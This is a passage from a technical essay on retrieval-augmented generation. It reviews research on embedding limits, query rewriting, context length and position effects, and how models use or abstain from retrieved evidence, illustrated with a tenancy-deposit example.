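Better training may fix some of these failures, but there is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents in which any set of k might be the right answer to some query. For each set, they required a query that scores every document in it above every document outside it, by a gap of at least 2γ. All embeddings have length 1. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the embeddings must contain at least

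d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

numbers. The proof is a matter of space. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points fit on a sphere in d dimensions if they have to keep that distance. Once the number of sets exceeds the number of places, some sets have no query that returns them with the required gap, however anyone words it. More training data can't help.

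The theorem concerns combinations of documents. A system can still find any single passage, because a query with the same embedding as the passage will find it. The limit matters for questions that need an unusual combination, such as a tenancy rule, a bankruptcy exception and a ruling on service of notices. Even then, embeddings of ordinary size are well above the minimum the theorem sets. For a million documents, sets of ten and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires an embedding of 52 numbers, and the models that Weller and colleagues tested use 1,024 to 4,096.

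Those models still failed a test that looks easy. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of invented people, listing what each person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models struggled to get 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100. BM25 was close to perfect because the queries and profiles used the same words. In a 46-profile version that replaced the original words with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one strong embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given the original 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt.

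The theorem can't explain why the embedding models did so badly. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the numbers directly, without using any text, embeddings of 12 numbers were enough for the 46 profiles. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues later proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that the length needed for the best possible separation grows only in proportion to k times the logarithm of the number of documents. For a given k, making a collection a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length.

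The query embedding is a more likely cause. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings in 20 search datasets fixed and used the known right answers to calculate the best query embedding they could find for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these embeddings found over 95% of the relevant documents. Real query embeddings rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. Training on sample questions did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that share few words with their answers, the larger of two trained models found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones.

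The 95% is an upper limit, because calculating the queries that reach it requires already knowing the right answers. A query has thousands of adjustable numbers and only a handful of right answers to separate from the rest, so it isn't surprising that some query succeeds. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect queries, but a broad class of learning methods would need an exponential number of steps to find that network. It is unknown whether real legal or medical search resembles that task. Still, their measurements suggest that changing the query is a sensible way to try to improve search.

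### Five ways to rewrite

Query rewriting changes the search text, or the text that describes an entry in the knowledge base, so that the two match better. A language model usually does this. The simplest form is paraphrase, which fixes mismatched vocabulary. For example, a rewriter can turn "When do I get my deposit back?" into "deadline for the lessor to repay the security". It can also cut irrelevant details, such as the dog and the neighbours, from a long account so that the embedding represents the legal question.

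Splitting the query into sub-questions helps when no single passage answers the whole query. The tenant's system could search separately for the deadline, the date it changed, and the landlord's grounds for withholding money. Each search then needs only one kind of passage, and no single embedding has to represent an unusual combination of topics. However, this works only for issues the rewriter identifies. If it doesn't identify unpaid rent as potentially relevant, it won't write a sub-question about it.

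Questions are also phrased differently from the statutes that answer them. HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, addresses this by having a language model write a hypothetical answer and searching with its embedding. The model might write, "The lessor must repay the security within 21 days of the end of the tenancy." The figure is wrong, but the sentence resembles the statute, and the system discards it after the search. A wrong concept does more harm than a wrong number, because an answer that mistakenly places deposits under consumer law will lead the search to consumer law.

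A related method searches once, lets the model answer from what it found, and includes that answer in the next query. Because the answer draws on real passages, it can contain terms that the user did not know and the model might not have thought of. The method suits questions in which one document supplies the name needed to find the next. Zhao and colleagues ran three such rounds, and their best overall system used this method, though plain semantic search did only slightly worse on average. A poor first result can also mislead every later search.

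The builder can also rewrite the entries instead of the query. An editor or a language model adds a plain-language description to each statute, the parties' names to each contract clause, or a description of typical conduct to each criminal charge. This brings the entries' vocabulary closer to the query's, and it can restore context that a passage lost when the builder split the document. The additions are made once, before any question arrives, so an expert can check them. A summary may drop an exception, so the answering model should still receive the original text.

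### When rewriting makes the search worse

A rewrite can also move a good query away from the passage it would have found. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested the most common arrangement, in which a model rewrites the query once, from a short instruction, without seeing any search results. The measure was nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores the top ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. If rel_i is the relevance of the document at position i, then

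DCG@10 = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10

and nDCG@10 is this sum divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. With one relevant document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if it is missing from the top ten.

A small language model, Ministral 8B, rewrote nearly every query in three datasets. Kotte averaged the relative change in nDCG@10 over four versions of the search system:

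| Dataset | Queries | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA, questions about finance | 648 | −9.0% |
| TREC-COVID, searches about the pandemic | 50 | +5.1% |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 300 | +0.3%, no significant change |

The financial result is solid because all four versions got worse, and so did the system when GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting. The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain because it is based on 50 queries and missed the stricter significance threshold that Kotte set to account for testing three datasets.

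Individual queries show how rewriting can hurt or help retrieval. One user asked whether they could "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The rewriter changed "transfer" to the more expert-sounding "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the score fell from 1 to 0. Another query asked how "taking over payments" works, and the rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms", although the question was about personal finance. On TREC-COVID, a rewrite replaced "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, with "COVID-19", the term most of the documents use, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

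Kotte concludes that a rewrite helps when it moves the query towards the collection's vocabulary and hurts when it moves the query away. About 95% of the financial rewrites replaced words, whether or not the results improved, so replacement alone does not explain the difference. The examples fit this account well, but the statistics support it less clearly. On the financial questions, the share of query words that also appear in the relevant documents fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%. On TREC-COVID, the new words in successful rewrites were on average 1,153 times as common in the collection as the old ones, against 2.7 times in harmful rewrites. A few extreme cases such as "COVID-19" produced the higher average, and the medians were much closer, at 2.5 and 2.0.

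One alternative is to rewrite only the queries that need it. Kotte calculated that a perfect selector, choosing the better of the original and the rewrite for every query, would raise nDCG@10 on the financial questions from 0.500 without rewriting to 0.530. But the selector Kotte trained to predict harmful rewrites did not reliably beat leaving every query alone, even with information about the right documents that a working system wouldn't have. Telling the rewriter in the prompt to keep all technical terms, names and numbers reduced the share of financial queries it harmed from 35% to 24%.

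In *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) report much better results from choosing a rewrite for each query. Their system picks one of five styles, such as simplifying or expanding, based on 17 features of the question, and learns by trial and error which style earns the highest score. The score combines a language model's rating of the answer with the answer's overlap in wording with a reference answer. The system beat the unchanged question in 87.5% of trials, compared with 44.9% for always paraphrasing and 27.2% for always expanding.

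We can learn little about search from these results because the experiment sent the rewritten questions straight to GPT-4o, without retrieval. Cho and colleagues also started from questions that GPT-4o could answer in their original wording, and used reworded versions from sets in which at least one rewording made it fail. On the original wordings, the system learned to leave the question unchanged almost every time. Wins could also be narrow. The reported totals work out to an average gain of about 0.09 per question on a scale from 0 to 1. The results do agree with Kotte on the danger of a fixed policy, particularly one that adds detail to every query.

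### The rewriter needs to know the field

Query rewriting can reintroduce the domain ignorance that retrieval is supposed to make up for. Changing "deposit" to "security" requires knowledge of the statute's wording. A rewriter that lacks the field's terms will produce the wrong query, and the answering model will not receive the passage that could have corrected it.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, using a Chinese licensing exam for people who sponsor share and bond issues. In one example, a user asks about "my wife and I" and a company called SUMEC, while the regulation uses the terms "immediate family members" and "State-controlled Mixed Ownership Enterprises". A general-purpose rewriter can infer the first term, but producing the second requires knowledge that the rules depend on the type of company and that SUMEC is of this type.

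Four existing rewriting methods, all using the same model with 7 billion parameters, led to exam scores between 38.1% and 44.4%. Two of the three systems without rewriting did better, at 45.8% and 50.3%. They also used different search models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting, but it gives no sign that a generic rewriter helped. Wang and colleagues then trained the rewriter on the exam textbooks, using next-word prediction as in pre-training, and on sample rewrites that GPT-4o had produced from questions and their answers. GPT-4o-mini answered the exam questions throughout, with its weights unchanged.

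| Rewriter | Exam score |
|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 42.8% |
| Trained on the textbooks | 48.9% |
| Trained on sample rewrites | 52.6% |
| Trained on both | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 61.7% |

The best result is above the exam's pass mark of 60%. In medicine, the trained rewriter raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 68.3% without rewriting to 71.1%, while a generic method lowered it to 66.2%. On a test of identifying legal issues, the figures were 81.0% without rewriting, 82.9% with the trained rewriter and 79.5% with the generic method.

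The remedy is to fine-tune the rewriter instead of the model that writes the answer. Another option is a larger model. GPT-4o got almost the same result with no extra training, presumably because it already knew more of the vocabulary. This option should improve as general models do, but it will help less with terms that never appeared in public text, such as a hospital's own abbreviations or a firm's internal names for its contracts.

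Training on the textbooks taught the rewriter more about searching than about the subject. When Wang and colleagues gave a related model the same kind of training and had it answer exam questions without retrieval, its score rose only from 19.6% to 20.3%. The trained rewriter also still made serious mistakes. When asked for the best treatment for stage III breast cancer, it produced a query about immunotherapy for metastatic pancreatic cancer, so even a perfect search engine would have returned passages about the wrong disease.

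## How much retrieved text to put in the context window

A larger k makes the model more likely to receive the needed passage, even when the search also returns near-identical rules, as in the tenancy example. But extra passages also lengthen the prompt and add more rules that don't apply, and either can make the answer worse.

### Window size, usable text and k

Developers state the exact size of a model's context window, which is a million tokens for some current models. Only tests can show how much of that text a model can use well, and the amount depends on the task. For example, a model might find a single date in 500,000 tokens but fail to compare two clauses in 50,000.

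The builder chooses k separately. OpenAI's search tool returns at most 16,000 tokens of passages by default, which is 1.6% of a million-token window, so builders seldom have to keep k low to fit the window. Apart from cost and speed, the only reason to keep it low is that the model may answer better with fewer passages.

### The trade-off as a formula

If a single passage holds what a question needs, the accuracy of the whole system is

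accuracy(k) = h(k) × a(k) + (1 − h(k)) × b(k)

Here h(k) is the hit rate, the share of questions whose needed passage is among the top k. The accuracy on those questions is a(k), and the accuracy on the rest is b(k). The hit rate cannot fall as k grows, because the top 20 passages include the top 10. b(k) is usually above zero because the model may know the answer from training, as the original RAG system sometimes did.

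These invented figures show how accuracy can rise and then fall:

| k | Hit rate, h | Accuracy with the passage, a | Accuracy without it, b | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 75% | 88% | 28% | 73% |
| 10 | 82% | 86% | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 78% | 20% | 71% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 15% | 66% |

When k goes from 10 to 20, the search finds the needed passage for 6 more questions in every 100, which adds about 3.5 points to overall accuracy. The declines in a and b subtract about 7.5 points, so overall accuracy drops by 4. A builder who looked only at the hit rate would choose 50 passages, which works less well than using five.

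In real data, a(k) can fall even if the model handles long prompts well. A question whose needed passage ranks 18th in the search may also be hard to answer, for example because it is oddly worded. Raising k to 20 adds that question to the group that a(k) measures and can lower the average. To isolate the effect of the extra text, an experiment has to keep the question and the needed passage fixed and change only the surrounding text.

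### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave each model 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens per question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list.

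Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only that passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with no passages, even though the answer was in the text it received.

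A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window four times as large gave nearly identical results on prompts that fit both versions. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested ordinary search results, where the answer might be missing, and found that using 50 passages instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3. The hit rate kept rising well after accuracy levelled off.

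The models' design may be part of the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the weakness mathematically from the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and finds that it is present before training begins. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), a model called Hunyuan-A13B at first had particular trouble with answers located 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but further training on long texts eased the problem substantially.

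The effect is now small for simple questions put to large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test with 500 questions in each of four languages, placing the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions in 500, so some of it may be chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Letting DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering made their results more even across positions.

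This retest was easier than the original in one respect. Li, Li and colleagues chose the 19 other documents at random, while the 2023 experiment used passages that resembled the answer. A legal search also returns similar passages, such as the 2026 version of the deposit rule or the version for shops.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when the surrounding text resembled the task. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other material. When the filler was similar problems without solutions, four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16 to 56 points lower with the target problem in the middle than at the end. When the filler was worked solutions, the two positions stayed within 6 points of each other for three of the four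 models, even at 64,000 tokens. In an earlier set of five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end.

These drops probably overstate the danger for retrieval, because the experiment moved the question itself and a RAG system can always put the question last. Repeating the question at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought every model back to within 4 points of its score with the question at the end. Each figure also comes from only 50 problems. Still, the results suggest that a test with unrelated filler can make a model look safer than it is with many similar statutes in the prompt.

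A good position may also help less with real search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position mattered little in practical retrieval because misleading passages also appear in the favoured positions. A builder can still put the highest-ranked passages at the ends with almost no extra work, but the favoured positions vary. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favoured text near the end and often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning.

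### The effect of length alone

Extra passages might do harm by distracting the model, or simply by making the prompt longer. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three numbers from a list of 50.

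The researchers also asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as with no text between them, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the addition task, Mistral's recitation score fell by 1 point, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

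They then removed the distraction in stages:

- **Blank space.** Spaces replaced the essays. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on addition and Mistral lost 30 on mathematics.
- **Masking.** The researchers blocked the models from attending to the filler at all, so that only the distance between evidence and question differed from the short prompt. Losses at 30,000 tokens ranged from 7.9 to 50 points.
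- **Evidence next to the question.** All the blank space came before the evidence, which removed the distance between evidence and question. The losses reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

Together, these controls are good evidence that longer input can worsen small models' performance even when it contains no distracting content. Du and colleagues link the effect to training, where models see some positions in a text far more often than others.

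According to the paper's summary, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% across five models, even with inputs well within their advertised context windows. That range mainly describes the two small models, and even they had some smaller losses, such as Llama's 5.4-point drop on mathematics with 7,500 tokens of essays. The phrase "perfect retrieval" is also too strong for some conditions, since Mistral's score for reciting the multiple-choice problems dropped by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

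The three closed models, tested only with blank space, mostly declined less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics and between 0 and 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on mathematics. The Claude figures look misprinted because two tasks have identical rows. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the experiment identifies a mechanism to test for, but its numbers should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

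In the proposed remedy, the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-context test, GPT-4o gained up to 4 points. The method depends on accurate copying. If the model copies the thirty-day rule but leaves out the exception for unpaid rent, the exception will be missing from the second prompt.

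### A few passages or the whole document

If a contract fits in the window, a builder can skip retrieval and supply all of it. Early results were mixed on whether this works better than retrieval. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found that supplying whole documents worked better on average, although the two methods gave the same answer to most questions. *GSM-∞* found that retrieval did as well or better on most existing long-context tests.

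Faulty tests explain some of the confusion. In ∞-bench, a popular set of questions about very long texts, testers cut out the middle of any document that exceeded the window, and the missing text sometimes contained the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, instead split such documents into parts that fitted, questioned a small model about each part and took a vote. The model's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, above the much stronger GPT-4o's 76.0% on the cut documents. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) also warns against cutting the middle of a text, which may contain the answer even if a model finds it hard to use.

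For their own comparison, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,326 questions about novels, company reports and research papers, and tested 11 models. The documents came close to filling windows of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The retrieval system supplied five passages of 600 tokens, found by hybrid search. The accuracy of a strong and a weak model on the longer documents was as follows:

| Task | GPT-4o, whole document | GPT-4o, retrieval | Qwen-2.5-7B, whole document | Qwen-2.5-7B, retrieval |
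|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a stated fact | 87.7% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| Reason or calculate | 79.4% | 70.3% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Compare two parts | 64.7% | 40.8% | 39.5% | 29.2% |
| Recognise that the answer is missing | 56.3% | 67.3% | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Whole documents helped both models answer comparison questions, which require two separate passages and often describe them too abstractly for a search to find. Retrieval helped both models abstain when the document did not contain the answer, but this advantage is partly an artefact of giving them less text. A model given five passages has little basis for stating that a 200-page report never mentions something, even if that is true. A lawyer checking whether a contract lacks a termination clause needs the whole contract searched or read.

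Averaged over all 11 models, retrieval scored 3.7 points higher than whole documents at 128,000 tokens. Almost all of that margin came from Mistral-Nemo, which scored 15.2% with whole documents and 53.3% with retrieval. Without that model, the average difference is 0.2 points. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did better with whole documents, by 7 to 10 points.

Using only five passages probably lowered the stronger models' retrieval scores. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of passages, k, from 5 to 30 for two models, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B kept rising as k increased. The 7-billion-parameter version peaked at an intermediate k and then declined, as in the invented table.

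With newer models, a search has to work better to be worth using. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3 on documents that fitted in their context windows. Five existing methods for selecting or compressing text all did worse on average than supplying the full documents. On the shorter LaRA documents, they scored 6 to 39 points lower.

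The researchers' method, TreeFuse, did slightly better than giving the model the whole document. A language model reads the document once and writes an outline that links a summary of each section to the original text. For each question, a model rates every section's relevance from 0 to 10, and BM25 adds sections with strong word matches. TreeFuse also includes the text directly under the headings above each chosen section, and it passes on the original wording instead of the summaries. On three sets of questions, this raised the average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 1.72 points and cut the text by 58.55%. On LaRA, the gain was only 0.42 points. Kimi-K2.6 improved by 3.77 points on the three sets and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.44, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. Careful selection can therefore match or slightly beat the full text, but a model must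 first read the full text to write the outline, so the method makes most sense for documents that people will ask about repeatedly.

None of these systems had to find the right document, because each question came with one. A law library will not fit in any context window, so a search still has to select statutes and judgments, but it can return larger units of text. If the search finds the deposit rule and the system supplies the whole chapter, the model also receives the exception for unpaid rent, which a search on the tenant's question would never have retrieved.

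Results at a million tokens are harder to find. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* lists BABILong as one test that extends to this length; it hides the facts for a reasoning problem in the prose of old books. But Zhang and colleagues found no scores from BABILong or six other families of long-context tests in the main result tables for four flagship models of 2026. The tables featured programming and web-browsing tasks instead. An advertised million-token window is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason over a million tokens of case files.

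### Choosing a method for each question

A system can also choose between retrieval and the whole document for each question. Self-Route, the method proposed in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs*, tries retrieval first and supplies the whole document only if the model replies that it can't answer from the passages. This saves most of the cost of long prompts, but it fails when the model answers confidently from incomplete evidence. If the passages include the thirty-day rule but not the exception, the model has no sign that anything is missing and may answer without the whole document.

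In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model decide, before any search, whether to retrieve passages or read the whole document. Their system, Pre-Route, considers the question and basic details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. It follows a fixed series of steps, which include estimating how scattered the relevant information is likely to be. They report that Pre-Route balances cost and accuracy better than Self-Route on LaRA and a second test.

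Processing 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B reportedly costs about $0.028, roughly 37 times as much as Self-Route's first attempt with 2,600 tokens. A small model trained to make Pre-Route's choice adds only $0.00016. These differences matter a great deal to a service that answers millions of routine questions, but three cents is trivial for a prosecutor's charging decision, so the case for a short prompt there has to rest on accuracy.

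Pre-Route's accuracy at choosing between retrieval and the whole document is harder to judge. With the fixed steps, it made the better choice 70% of the time, compared with about 53% when the model chose without them. Chen and colleagues count retrieval as the better choice whenever the two methods tie. In their tests with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the whole document was the better choice for only 18% of questions, so always retrieving would have been right 82% of the time. They also argue that models have a hidden ability to choose well, because accuracy without the fixed steps rose to 87% when they took the best of eight attempts. But with only two options, at least one of eight random guesses would be right 99.6% of the time.

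### Setting k fairly

No single k suits every system, so builders have to test several values. They must then measure the chosen setting's accuracy on new questions, because luck tends to inflate the best score in the first test. Suppose five settings are all truly 75% accurate and a builder tries each on 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the five would score about 80% on average. Running all five on the same questions makes their errors overlap, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

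Publishing the whole curve over k is more useful than publishing only the best point. If h(k), a(k) and b(k) are reported separately, a hospital can see whether its system needs a better search or a better reader. Evaluations should also report passage length, since 20 passages can total 2,000 tokens or 16,000. A comparison with whole documents is fair only if the builder has tuned k for the model being tested. The test questions should include some that involve similar-looking rules and some where the answer is missing.

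The builder has to repeat the test whenever the answering model changes, because a newer model can be worse in some respects. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points when a mathematics problem moved to the middle of a 64,000-token prompt filled with worked solutions, while the older MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88. But on science questions in an 8,000-token prompt, the newer model lost 22 points and the older one lost 6. A new embedding model or a larger collection also requires a retest, since either can change the hit rate at every k.

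## Whether the model uses the evidence, and what it does without it

The third premise is that the model uses the right passage once the search has found it. A model can answer wrongly because it misread or ignored good evidence, or because it answered without enough evidence. The first problem requires a model that uses evidence better, while the second requires a better search or a model that abstains more readily.

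### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the two problems with a definition. A question and a supplied text have sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. This is stricter than relevance. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage on what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory. Contradictory text is also insufficient, as when a search returns both the thirty-day and the fourteen-day deposit rule with no dates.

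Context can be sufficient even when the plausible answer it supports is false. For example, an out-of-date statute that gives the landlord thirty days is sufficient context for the tenant's question. A checker can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but judging sufficiency doesn't detect false sources.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient context** | Usually right, unless the model misreads the passage | The tenant gets no date although the statute is in the prompt |
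| **Insufficient context** | A guess or an answer from memory, which may be right | The safe response, though the model may have known the answer |

Joren and colleagues used 452 questions on time-sensitive facts and two sets of 500 that mostly require combining facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each question's context was sufficient, and a language model sorted the answers into correct, abstained and wrong. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Gemini's judgments of sufficiency were 93% accurate. The answers to those 115 questions divided as follows:

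| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
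| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude rarely answered wrongly when the context contained the evidence, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when the evidence was missing. All five models still abstained more often than they answered wrongly on insufficient context. But on the three larger sets, Joren and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions, especially when a question needed several facts. The table's percentages for insufficient context come from only 52 questions, so a single answer changes a model's percentage by about two points.

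On the larger sets, the leading models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions that the model could answer correctly by guessing. In other cases, the model already knew the answer or used its own knowledge to fill a gap in the passages. A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would discard these correct answers.

Retrieval also made models abstain less overall. Claude's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, because a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the second figure covers only the questions for which the supplied text was insufficient, and these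 were probably harder than the rest.

### Abstention in newer models

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. Their collection held the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 questions were about things the wiki documented only later. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

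| Retrieval | Admitted not knowing (unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages, one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model asks | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Here retrieval made models abstain more often. The studies measured abstention differently, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the earlier result. Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions the system could not answer, while Joren and colleagues' overall rate also included questions that retrieval had made answerable. Even with one search, the models failed to abstain on about 44% of the unanswerable questions. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention.

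Many of these failures were denials. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would provide none. The correct answer was four, but the item had been added to the game after the cut-off. A lawyer who asks about an offence enacted last month could similarly be told that no such offence exists, which sounds much more authoritative than "I don't know".

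For some questions, the model should answer one part and abstain on another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that earlier tests score one answer per question, even though the evidence may cover only part of the question. If a tenant asks about both the deadline and the interest, the model should give the date from the statute and say that no passage covers interest.

### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

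A model should follow a passage that reports a change it did not learn in training, such as an amended deadline or a withdrawn drug, but not a passage that is out of date, comes from another jurisdiction or contains a misprint. The model often can't distinguish these cases, so the best policy depends on how reliable each source is.

Suppose that passages from a well-kept legal collection are right 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the passage is

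0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%

If unvetted web pages are right 80% of the time and the model is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 17%. Telling the model to trust the passages is therefore sensible in the first system but harmful in the second.

By default, current models mostly follow the documents they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed a document that contradicted its knowledge 98.2% of the time in a single exchange. In a longer conversation designed to strengthen the conflict, the rate fell to 84.0%, ranging from 94.6% where the model's knowledge was least certain to 71.0% where it was most certain. Gemini followed the document about 96% of the time even in the longer conversation, but only 11.8% of the time when prompted to rely on its own knowledge. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt can therefore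 affect whether a model follows the document more than the certainty of its knowledge does.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle text that conflicts with what they already know. It hid false statements in a long text, for example that black coffee contains steamed milk, and the model had to accept the statement to work out which character could not drink it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash remained accurate. When the hidden statement was false rather than true, accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for the open model GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. The test rewards faithfulness to the text, which is what a lawyer wants from a model reading a contract with unusual definitions. The same behaviour would be dangerous if the text were a drug reference with a misprinted dose.

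*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested how three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, respond to a false passage. In a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for instance, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer". He put the altered passage among four that did not contain the answer and told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient. When no passage contained an answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With a false passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

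The models had little chance of noticing the error, because they could answer only 12% of these questions without documents and no other passage contradicted the false one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models ignore what they know. It does show that allowing models to abstain does little to protect against a false source, because a passage with a wrong answer still looks sufficient to answer the question.

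### Relevant passages and distracting ones

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, came close to testing the first premise directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Llama 4 model and Qwen3-Next-80B, and called a question hard for a model if it answered wrongly without documents. Given one relevant passage, the models answered 62% to 81% of the hard questions correctly on three sets of factual questions, but only 35% to 44% on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning.

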